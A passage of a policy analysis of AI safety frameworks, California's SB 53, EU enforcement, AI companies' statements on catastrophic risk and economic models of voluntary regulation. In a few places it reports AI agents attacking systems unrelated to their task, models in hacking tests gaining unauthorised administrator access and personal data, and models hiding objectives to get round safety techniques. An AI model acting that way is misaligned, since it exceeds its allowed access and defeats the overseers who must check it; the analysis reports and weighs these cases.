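OpenAI uses its compliance framework as both its Californian framework and the public summary of its European one. It designed this framework to meet the "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI's voluntary framework can go beyond the law and does not depend on the computing thresholds that determine which models the laws cover.

Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy narrow and uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from it. For example, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, and the European Code includes manipulation.

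Separate documents are sensible, since a company would find it harder to explain its own priorities in a document that also had to include every legal definition. But the separation may also determine which promises a court can enforce. OpenAI names its compliance framework as its framework under SB 53. In that document's section on safeguards, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the section omits the voluntary framework's promise to halt development at the Critical level.

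If OpenAI broke the promise to halt, it could argue that it had still complied with the framework that SB 53 covers. The attorney general could reply that, in OpenAI's own words, the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The attorney general could also use the ban on misleading statements, which is not limited to that framework. That would be a harder case, because a company can make a promise honestly and break it later.

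OpenAI's summary of the harm threshold is also slightly narrower than the statute. It mentions more than 50 fatalities but leaves out serious injuries, so it would not include a chemical release that seriously injured 200 people and killed none. The omission probably has little legal effect, since OpenAI adopts California's definition elsewhere and presents the figure only as an example of what that definition covers.

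### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose one company promises not to release a model until outside experts have spent 1,000 hours trying to jailbreak it, and another promises "appropriate" testing. Both release a model after 600 hours of testing. The first has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million, while the second can argue that 600 hours was appropriate. A lawyer for either company would prefer the vaguer wording. The law would then discourage the firm commitments that Stelling and colleagues scored highly.

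Stanford Law School similarly argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" where catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated abilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

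It is hard to tell whether the law has made companies' frameworks vaguer. xAI weakened some of its wording from "will" to "may" in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic replaced some firm commitments with goals that are "not hard commitments" in February 2026, after the act took effect, but it gave other reasons. The $1 million penalty may also be too small to influence how a very large company writes its framework, although a public lawsuit would cost the company more than the fine.

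Defenders of SB 53 answer with the principle of "trust but verify", which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Newsom convened the group that wrote the report after he vetoed SB 1047. Singer and colleagues explain that AI changes so fast that legislatures risk locking in ineffective rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious danger if they wait. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose their evidence. Governments can then check that evidence and use what they learn to write better rules.

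Several people who worked on the report have since joined organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's authors, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, now works at OpenAI. Another author, Michael Chen, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

The argument against writing detailed tests into a statute is persuasive. Anthropic dropped several specific rules because the science had changed or could not support them, and a legislature would have found that harder. But a company cannot use vagueness to escape every duty. xAI released Grok 4 without the report it had promised. A large frontier developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, even if it never promised one.

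The argument is a weaker defense of SB 53 in the form that passed, because the act relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries, but the act gives it no power to inspect a model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the act. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state still has to make.

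Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is more favorable to SB 53, describing the regular reports as a continuous feedback loop and the definition of catastrophic risk as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The first point is fair, but the second goes too far. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a company misleads the public, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or breaks its own framework. The law does not penalize a company for exposing the public to a catastrophic risk that it has honestly disclosed and managed as it promised.

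New York's requirement for detail and the Illinois audits will each address part of the problem. The European Code goes furthest, because a regulator can challenge an inadequate framework as well as a company's failure to follow it. Much still depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets the word "measurable". OpenAI calls its hacking tiers measurable thresholds, although they describe abilities in words. Its public framework has no tiers for manipulation, an area where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

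### Who enforces the rules

The EU's AI Office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers to demand information, evaluate models, impose fines and require companies to reduce risks. A company with €50 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The Office can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

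The AI Office prefers to begin with discussion. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office has received information from companies and held technical "compliance dialogues" with them since August 2025. It intends to continue these dialogues and to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Private discussions may correct a problem faster than a court case, but outsiders cannot see which companies had to change their practices. The Office also needs people who can judge a company's technical arguments. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and offer technical specialists much higher pay.

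In California, only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties under the framework rules. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will contain only anonymized and combined information, so the public may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible.

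## Catastrophic-risk language in company statements

California forbids frontier developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but lets them decide how much to say about it and in what tone. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, while Meta's complained that too many people who build AI talk of "doom".

### How four companies describe the danger

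Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. The agents did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved just as badly could seize the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

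That would count as severe harm under OpenAI's voluntary framework. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking, so it would cover such agents only if they crossed its threshold for sabotage.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would, on its own, give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. His other proposals need cooperation. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, but he now thinks that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

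Anthropic had asked for strong rules before this. In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that independent evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports and that regulators have authority "with teeth".

OpenAI uses calmer language. Its *Public policy agenda* treats frontier safety as a matter of national security and public safety, and lists the risks as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments should decide the speed of progress, rather than any single lab, company or interest group.

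Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects much of this language. He accepts in *The Future is for Everyone* that the challenges will be greater than with earlier technologies, but he thinks the larger danger is that a few institutions will control AI. He calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. Mion (2026) reported on the piece on 10 August in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

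Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared what the companies have asked for.

| Company | Government's role before a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block one that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Yes, with safeguards for independence such as assigning assessors at random |
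| OpenAI | An existing federal center becomes the main testing body; OpenAI does not address whether it could halt a release | Yes, as one of three things every state law should require |
| Google | A new body, funded by industry and supervised by government, receives each company's own certification of a much more capable model | Yes, every year, at first mainly to check whether a company followed its own process |
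| Meta | Companies share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training; no review before release | Not mentioned |

Anthropic uses the most alarming language and would give the government the most power, while Meta ranks lowest on both. Google prefers certification to letting officials block releases at their discretion. Its proposed audits, like those in Illinois, would not at first assess whether a company's process was good enough.

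These positions are consistent with sincere belief, but they also suit each company's business. Zuckerberg plans to offer free AI tools to billions of people, and he argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Self-interest is as much a reason to discount his reassurance as it is to discount Amodei's alarm. Some of Meta's other statements are less reassuring. Its framework lists loss of control as a catastrophic outcome, and Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes the company's chief AI officer as finding it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

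### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Before the filing, journalists had wondered how securities lawyers would describe the risk that AI could end the world. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered its own draft of the warning.

Risk factors take up 93 of the document's 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Those of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology is not generally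 seen as a threat to civilization, used 50,400 words.

A company has very different incentives when it writes a prospectus than when it writes an essay. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, meaning one important to a reasonable investor, or omits one they needed to avoid being misled. The company can be liable even if the mistake was innocent. What investors can recover depends on how far the shares fall below the price they paid, up to the offering price. Anthropic's sale raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If those shares lost a quarter of their value because the company had concealed a danger, buyers could claim about $20 billion.

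Adding another paragraph of warnings, by contrast, does a company almost no harm, so its lawyers have good reason to include risks that its managers consider unlikely. Anthropic's statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is therefore weak evidence of how likely its leaders think such outcomes are. Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity is more informative. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports this estimate alongside the filing.

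Anthropic's disclosures about the present are better evidence, because an investor could prove them false. It reported that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this may make their alignment harder to measure.

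The website The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe as ordinary business risks, such as liability and reputational damage. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic warns shareholders that a serious accident at any AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, but it also mentions the threat to humanity.

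Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticized OpenAI for dropping its persuasion category, still thought Anthropic had played down the danger in its S-1 filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. His complaint gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic exaggerates danger to attract money, since the filing was written for investors and is less alarming than Amodei's essay of six weeks earlier.

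### Who gains from the warnings?

People who call this language self-serving are making at least four different claims, and the evidence for one may be no help to another.

The blogger Rod Trent argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that Anthropic uses talk of "existential risk" as marketing, to advertise how powerful its products are. Quartz similarly read an earlier essay by Amodei as a "positioning statement". The best evidence for this view is that Anthropic emphasizes safety to attract business customers. Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential together are, in some ways, its main selling point.

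This shows that Anthropic profits from a reputation for handling danger well, which is different from profiting from the danger. Kornbluh quotes the prospectus's warning that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A bank choosing between two models would hardly prefer one for that reason, but it might trust a company that admits this more than one that keeps quiet. Trent also finds the timing suspicious, because the September essay followed within days of a resignation and a company report on misuse. But the person who resigned, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, said that people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and it seems unlikely that a marketing department arranged that.

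*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors as well as employees and the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Both the warnings and the sales pitch assume that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful, an idea investors have reason to like. Anthropic's founders also wrote to investors about helping the world avoid AI's dangers. But if the company's bankers had thought that talk of catastrophe raised the share price, the prospectus would probably have contained more of it. The success of the sale shows only that the warnings did not scare investors away.

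David Sacks claimed in 2025 that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that hurt smaller rivals. Trent calls the word "frontier" a moat, and the signatories of the November statement accuse the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Pielemeier and colleagues note that some competitors have objected to the companies' proposals, citing Cohere, a smaller developer.

Some of the best evidence for this claim comes from Amodei, who writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Suppose the leading company's model scores 160 on an ability index, a rival's scores 150, and a new rule lets each company improve by 10 points a year. After a year the scores are 170 and 160, and the leader keeps its 10-point lead. If the rule instead barred everyone from going above 170 until safeguards were ready, the rival could catch up.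 Both rules might make AI safer, but the leader would have a commercial reason to prefer the first.

Anthropic answers that it wants lighter rules for small companies. Lawfare found that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to reduce the hurdles for young companies that do not work at the frontier. This answers the charge well for a start-up that builds a medical chatbot, but not for a well-funded challenger close behind the leaders, because a limit on the rate of progress would hold it back. Karpf reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's proposal. They may have recognized the danger or seen an advantage in a rule that keeps the leading companies in front, and they may well have done both.

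Other critics argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is doing now. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument against an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They wanted people to focus instead on the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power.

Amodei made a remark in June 2026 that fits their complaint, describing public opposition to data centers as largely a symbol of wider economic anxieties about AI. Yet four months later Anthropic told investors that data centers had caused controversy over their environmental impact, their use of land and water, and their share of limited power supplies. People who object to a data center because of their water supply could reasonably feel that Amodei had not addressed their concern.

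However, in the same proposals he asked for better data on jobs lost to AI and suggested wage insurance, so he was not talking only about the distant future. Concern about present harm can also help the case for rules on catastrophic risk. Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that laws requiring companies to test whether chatbots push people toward self-harm could lead to broader measures. Experiments can test whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns.

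### Critics who believe the danger is real

Several of Anthropic's harshest critics think Amodei is right about the danger and that his company is behaving badly. More than 1,000 people signed the November statement within a week, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and leaders of PauseAI. Both organizations want AI development to stop. The signatories don't all agree about the danger. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, also signed.

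They share a charge of inconsistency. Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The prospectus is strong evidence for it. In September Amodei wrote that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement was Anthropic's core business plan, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Zuckerberg, who is much less worried, similarly does not understand why people who believe that AI will take most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it.

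Amodei addresses the tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. A careful company can set an example, and competition for staff and customers then leads its rivals to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For instance, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

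There is some evidence that rivals follow Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI announced its pilot with outside evaluators about two months after Amodei promised something similar. The White House was also encouraging such steps by then, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. It is harder to tell whether these gains outweigh the extra speed that Anthropic adds to the race, and Amodei estimates neither. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

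Mills adds that shareholder pressure could worsen the conflict between speed and safety. But Anthropic's founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. New shareholders will therefore find it hard to force the company to hurry, and the founders will be less able to blame shareholder pressure if it does.

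The critics have interests too. The Center for AI Safety, which led the statement, is run by Dan Hendrycks, who has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. One of xAI's co-founders also signed. Tegmark's institute graded Anthropic above every other company it assessed, yet he signed a statement that it is not safe. Both judgments can be right, since a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe. In March, Tegmark said that all the labs give in to their incentives, but Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

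### How would a sincere company behave?

A company that believed its warnings would sometimes give up money or market position because of them. Amodei says Anthropic has done this many times. The clearest recent case is its refusal to agree that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could drive away customers however it ends.

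This is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for a principle, but the principle concerned surveillance and weapons, so it is weaker evidence of whether the company believes its warnings of runaway AI. The refusal also helped Anthropic's app, which rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. The company could hardly have counted on that, and it does little to make up for a fight with the federal government.

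Amodei has said that in the summer of 2022 he held back a powerful model because of its risks, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT to wide attention. Futurism calls this "mythologizing". If the account is right, Anthropic may have given up an early lead in the market. But it was a small company then, and in February 2026, when it had far more to lose, it dropped its commitment to pause.

It now offers to slow down only if others do. A sincere company might do this because it expects less careful rivals to take its place, and a strategic one because it could win praise for an offer it would probably never have to honor. OpenAI uses calmer language but delayed parts of Astra's development in August, so the strength of a company's warnings is a poor guide to how much it will hold back.

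A second test is whether a company supports rules that would bind it. Anthropic's proposed agency could block Anthropic's own models, and random assignment of assessors would stop the company from choosing a friendly one. The proposal would also require companies to report stolen weights within 15 days, a stricter rule than California's. A company that only wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have little reason to add these provisions. Still, a company risks little by proposing a law that Congress may never pass, and the best-prepared company may expect to comply more easily than its rivals. Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators is better evidence because the company accepted them before any law required it to.

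OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 but later proposed audits and incident reporting much like those in the bill, Tech Policy Press notes in *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*. Tech Policy Press offers the sympathetic explanation that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state making the rules. If so, it has since changed its mind about at least some state rules, since it supports the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

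Outsiders have the most difficulty checking whether companies lobby in private for what they support in public. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a forum post that accuses Anthropic of systematically trying to weaken strong rules in California, New York and the EU while presenting itself as a supporter of robust oversight. Much of what lobbyists say stays private, and the amendments that become public are often ambiguous. A company that asks legislators to remove a penalty may be trying to save a bill that would otherwise fail, or to ensure that the law has little effect. Publishing everything it sends to legislators would help outsiders tell the difference and would do a sincere company little harm.

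Even proof of a selfish motive would not show that a warning was false. Evaluators would still have to test the claim itself. Neither the break-in at Hugging Face nor Astra's test results show that agents could soon take over the internet. But Amodei expects that such agents could exist at some point between March and September 2027, and evaluators can test in a simulated network how close the best models have come.

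## Economic theories of voluntary rules and regulation

Outsiders can rarely see why a company adopts a safety framework, but economists have modeled how companies with different motives would behave. Most of this work concerns pollution. In some models, voluntary action prevents a law, and in others it leads to one.

### How a voluntary rule forestalls a law

In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), firms can forestall a law because campaigning for one is expensive. In their 1998 working paper, which includes the proofs, firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to campaign. If it does, both sides pay for lobbying, and how strict the law is depends on how much each spends.

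Suppose a mandatory rule would be worth $60 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $20 million. The public would gain a net $40 million by campaigning, so a voluntary rule worth $40 million would seem enough to prevent the mandatory one and leave the public no worse off. The firms would avoid both a stricter rule and the cost of fighting it.

In the model, voluntary action leaves the public better off than a campaign alone would, because a campaign can build on what firms have already done. Voluntary action raises the total protection that a campaign would win and lowers what the public would spend on lobbying. Suppose a campaign would bring the public a net gain of $40 million if firms offered nothing, and every $5 million of voluntary protection adds $1 million to that gain. An offer of $40 million would not prevent a campaign, because campaigning would then gain the public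 $48 million. The firms would have to offer $50 million, which is $10 million more than the public would have gained by campaigning without an offer.

The table extends the example to other campaign costs, assuming that firms would rather fight than offer more than $55 million.

| Cost of a campaign | Net gain from campaigning if firms offer nothing | Offer needed to forestall it | What happens | Public's net gain |
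|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $0 | $0 | No law and no voluntary rule | $0 |
| $40 million | $20 million | $25 million | Voluntary rule | $25 million |
| $20 million | $40 million | $50 million | Voluntary rule | $50 million |
| $14 million | $46 million | $57.5 million | Firms refuse, and the public wins a law | $46 million |

Firms regulate themselves most when campaigns for regulation are cheap enough to be a threat but not so cheap that preventing them costs too much. In the last row, a cheaper campaign leaves the public slightly worse off, so Maxwell and colleagues doubt that governments should always subsidize groups that press for regulation.

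Each firm would like the others to pay for the voluntary measures that prevent a law, so without coordination, firms can prevent one only when a fairly small effort is enough. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favor letting competitors coordinate on voluntary limits.

### When the public loses

The public's gain depends on firms keeping their promises. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary measures are binding, as when a firm builds a cleaner process into its factory. A company can change a safety framework much more easily than a factory process. In the simple version of the example, the public gives up its campaign in exchange for a voluntary rule it believes is worth $40 million. If the rule delivers only $10 million, the public loses $30 million.

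Lyon later argued in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) that the public is unlikely to lose much from voluntary action, because if it falls short, activists can still campaign with the resources they have saved. This argument is reasonable for pollution that people can measure and later reduce, but it is less reassuring for AI. Outsiders often cannot tell how well a company protects its model weights, and they might discover a weak safeguard against biological weapons only after an attack.

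The public can lose even if every firm keeps its voluntary commitments. Maxwell and colleagues have to assume that one side's lobbying does not greatly change how effective the other side's is, because otherwise voluntary action could weaken the threat of a campaign. Suppose frameworks help lobbyists persuade legislators that the problem is under control, and a campaign would now gain the public only $25 million. A voluntary rule worth $25 million would then forestall the campaign, leaving the public $15 million worse off than if the firms had done nothing. Critics of the AI frameworks fear something close to this.

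Even when the assumptions hold, the comparison is only between a voluntary rule and the law the public would otherwise have won. A voluntary rule can be even weaker than that law, which Maxwell and colleagues show would itself be too weak, partly because each member of a large public leaves the lobbying to others.

They tested part of the theory on 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not then restrict. Emissions fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, after a new federal law made companies disclose them. States where more people belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two conservation groups, had lower emissions per dollar of goods shipped. This supports the prediction that firms do more when they face a greater threat of regulation, but it does not show that their efforts prevented any laws or left the public better off. Disclosure may also have embarrassed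 firms into acting, regardless of what they expected from legislators.

This model leaves out some ways activists may respond to voluntary action. In a later model from Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a firm regulates itself to prevent a law, while activists keep up a boycott to make one more likely.

Governments can also weaken the case for a law by sponsoring voluntary programs. After industry defeated President Clinton's proposed energy tax in 1993, his administration turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes. Lyon points out that firms have more reason to fight a law if they expect a friendly program to follow its defeat. The argument is weaker for AI commitments that offer companies little besides good publicity.

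### How a voluntary rule invites a law

A firm may want the opposite of what its industry wants. Lyon compares two cases from the chemical industry. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical manufacturers' association required all its members to join a safety program called Responsible Care, partly to forestall regulation.

DuPont was the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and profit margins were low. In 1988, acting alone, it volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. Two years later governments tightened an international agreement, replacing a planned 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont gained the most because it was well ahead in developing substitutes.

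Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, explains how a step like DuPont's can persuade a government. In his model, the government knows how much harm a dirty technology does, but not what the clean one costs. It would require the clean technology if it were cheap, but suspects that it is expensive. Two firms know the cost, and one, the leader, can use the clean technology more cheaply than its rival.

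The leader would profit from a rule whether or not compliance is cheap, because the rule would hurt its rival more. The government therefore has no reason to believe the leader's claim that compliance is cheap. The leader is more convincing if it switches to the clean technology before any rule exists. The profits below are from one of Denicolò's numerical examples, rescaled so that each firm earns 100 when both use the dirty technology.

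| | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit if only it switches | 100 | 56 |
| Leader's profit under a rule for both firms | 156 | 127 |
| Rival's profit under the same rule | 25 | 14 |

If the technology is cheap, switching early costs the leader nothing, and it earns an extra 56 once the rule is in place. If the technology is expensive, switching early costs the leader 44, and it earns back only 27 under the rule. When the periods before and after the rule matter equally, only a leader with cheap technology will switch early, so a government that sees the leader switch can safely conclude that the rule is affordable.

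The signal becomes unreliable if the later period matters more than about 1.65 times as much as the earlier one, for instance because it lasts longer. A leader with expensive technology may then switch too, hoping to mislead the government. Sometimes the leader succeeds, and the government imposes a rule that does more harm than good.

Karnofsky's argument that frameworks show safety measures to be feasible is similar, although it does not require a selfish motive. When OpenAI disclosed the cost of monitoring Astra, it gave legislators useful evidence about what a monitoring requirement might cost. But a smaller developer could find the same safeguard much harder to afford. A real legislature would have to find out how much more the rival would pay, which the government in the model already knows.

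Voluntary action in Denicolò's model also gives no information about whether the danger is real, because the government already knows how large the harm is. A company's heavy spending on safeguards against catastrophe may be evidence that its leaders believe in the danger, but the model does not show this.

### Rules that burden rivals

A firm can use signaling to obtain a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself, or it can simply lobby for one. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman listed regulation among the ways a firm can raise its rivals' costs, and in 1991 Scott Barrett applied the idea to environmental rules.

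The leader can gain from a rule without having better technology if the rule keeps new competitors out. In another of Denicolò's examples, on the same scale, a newcomer must spend 90 to enter a market. Without a rule, it would earn 100, so it enters, and the established firm also earns 100. With a rule that raises both firms' running costs equally, the newcomer would earn only 77, so it stays out. The established firm then has the market to itself and earns 172, despite its higher costs.

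California's gasoline standards may be a real case. The oil industry's association strongly opposed the rules the state adopted in 1992, but Arco supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to base its standards on that fuel. The industry became more concentrated after the rules took effect, which suggests Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense.

Such a rule can still be good policy. Lyon thinks the environmental benefits of phasing out CFCs probably outweighed any loss of competition. Someone who accuses an AI company of seeking regulatory capture therefore has to show both that the company would profit from the rule and that the rule does the public more harm than good. The effect on competition also depends on whom the rule covers. California's framework requirement does little to keep start-ups out of the market, because it exempts them.

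### Commitments with sanctions in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether commitments can make an AI race safer if somebody punishes those who break them. In the model, pairs of developers compete for a large prize. Each developer can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them to work faster and risk a disaster that would destroy its own winnings. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

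In the main example, a developer that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent, developers choose to take precautions without outside pressure. If it is below about 33 percent, they skip precautions and earn more as a group by doing so. Between those figures, they would all earn more if everyone took precautions, but each has an incentive to skip them.

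Two developers can agree beforehand to be careful. If one agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, but nobody punishes a developer that refuses to agree. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to agree, be careful if the other developer also agrees, punish it if it cheats, and cut corners if it refuses. A developer then gains no advantage over the other by refusing. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do has a similar logic.

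The results depend heavily on how severe the sanction is and how much it slows the partner who imposes it. In the main example, the sanction cuts the speed of a developer who breaks the agreement from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer. This works well if punishing slows the partner only a little. If the partner loses as much speed as the developer being punished, some developers agree to be careful and then cut corners anyway. When an institution does the punishing, a penalty half as large only slows the offender to a careful developer's speed, and safety improves less.

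Most existing penalties for breaking a framework are much weaker than this. California's fines would not noticeably slow a large AI company. The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market comes closer.

Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments can work better than punishing everyone who takes risks, because blanket punishment also discourages risks worth taking. But their model counts a disaster only as a loss to the developer that caused it, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as worth taking. If a disaster also caused everyone else losses worth ten times the prize, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent, which would greatly weaken the case against blanket punishment. The model also has no legislature, so it cannot show whether commitments delay a law.

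### Which facts would tell the models apart?

Denicolò compares his predictions with those of the forestalling models. Together with the cases above, they suggest several things to look for.

| Evidence | Firms want to forestall a law | A leading firm wants a law |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts voluntarily | Most of the industry, often together | One firm, or a few with lower compliance costs |
| When they act | As the threat of a law grows | While the government thinks a rule would cost too much |
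| What they say about a mandatory rule | They oppose it | The leader welcomes it, while rivals oppose it |
| What happens next | No law, or a weaker one | A law that resembles the leader's practice |
| Effect on the market | No particular firm gains | The leader gains at its rivals' expense |

AI companies have acted partly like firms trying to forestall regulation and partly like firms that support it. The sixteen companies at Seoul made their promises jointly, an approach that *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) found most effective at reducing demand for regulation. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since supported some mandatory rules, and California's law borrowed from the companies' frameworks.

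Firms may have acted voluntarily to forestall regulation even if a law followed, as Denicolò acknowledges. The law might have been stricter without the voluntary action, or the firms might have tried to prevent it and failed. A company's support for a law is also ambiguous, because the company may back a mild law to avoid a stricter one.

The provisions a company asks for are evidence of its motives. A company that wants to burden its rivals should favor detailed requirements that it already meets. One that wants to avoid strict regulation should prefer to write its own standards, as SB 53 largely allows. Neither motive would lead a company to seek a rule that costs it more than it costs its competitors, so lobbying for one would be good evidence that the company was worried about the danger itself.

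## Experiments and surveys on support for mandatory rules

Models of forestalling assume that people who want a law will want it less once firms have acted voluntarily. Researchers have tested this for environmental rules and for companies' conduct abroad by telling randomly chosen groups different things about what firms have done, then asking everyone the same question about a law. No known experiment has shown people AI companies' safety commitments and then measured their support for a law, so the evidence on AI comes from related studies and opinion polls.

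### When the whole industry joins

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on six environmental issues with voters, activists and government officials. They varied how many firms had joined a voluntary program and how much those firms were doing, then measured support for a strict rule, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

The activists were 2,374 people affiliated with Audubon, an American bird conservation society. When they read nothing about a voluntary program, their support for strict rules was 69 points.

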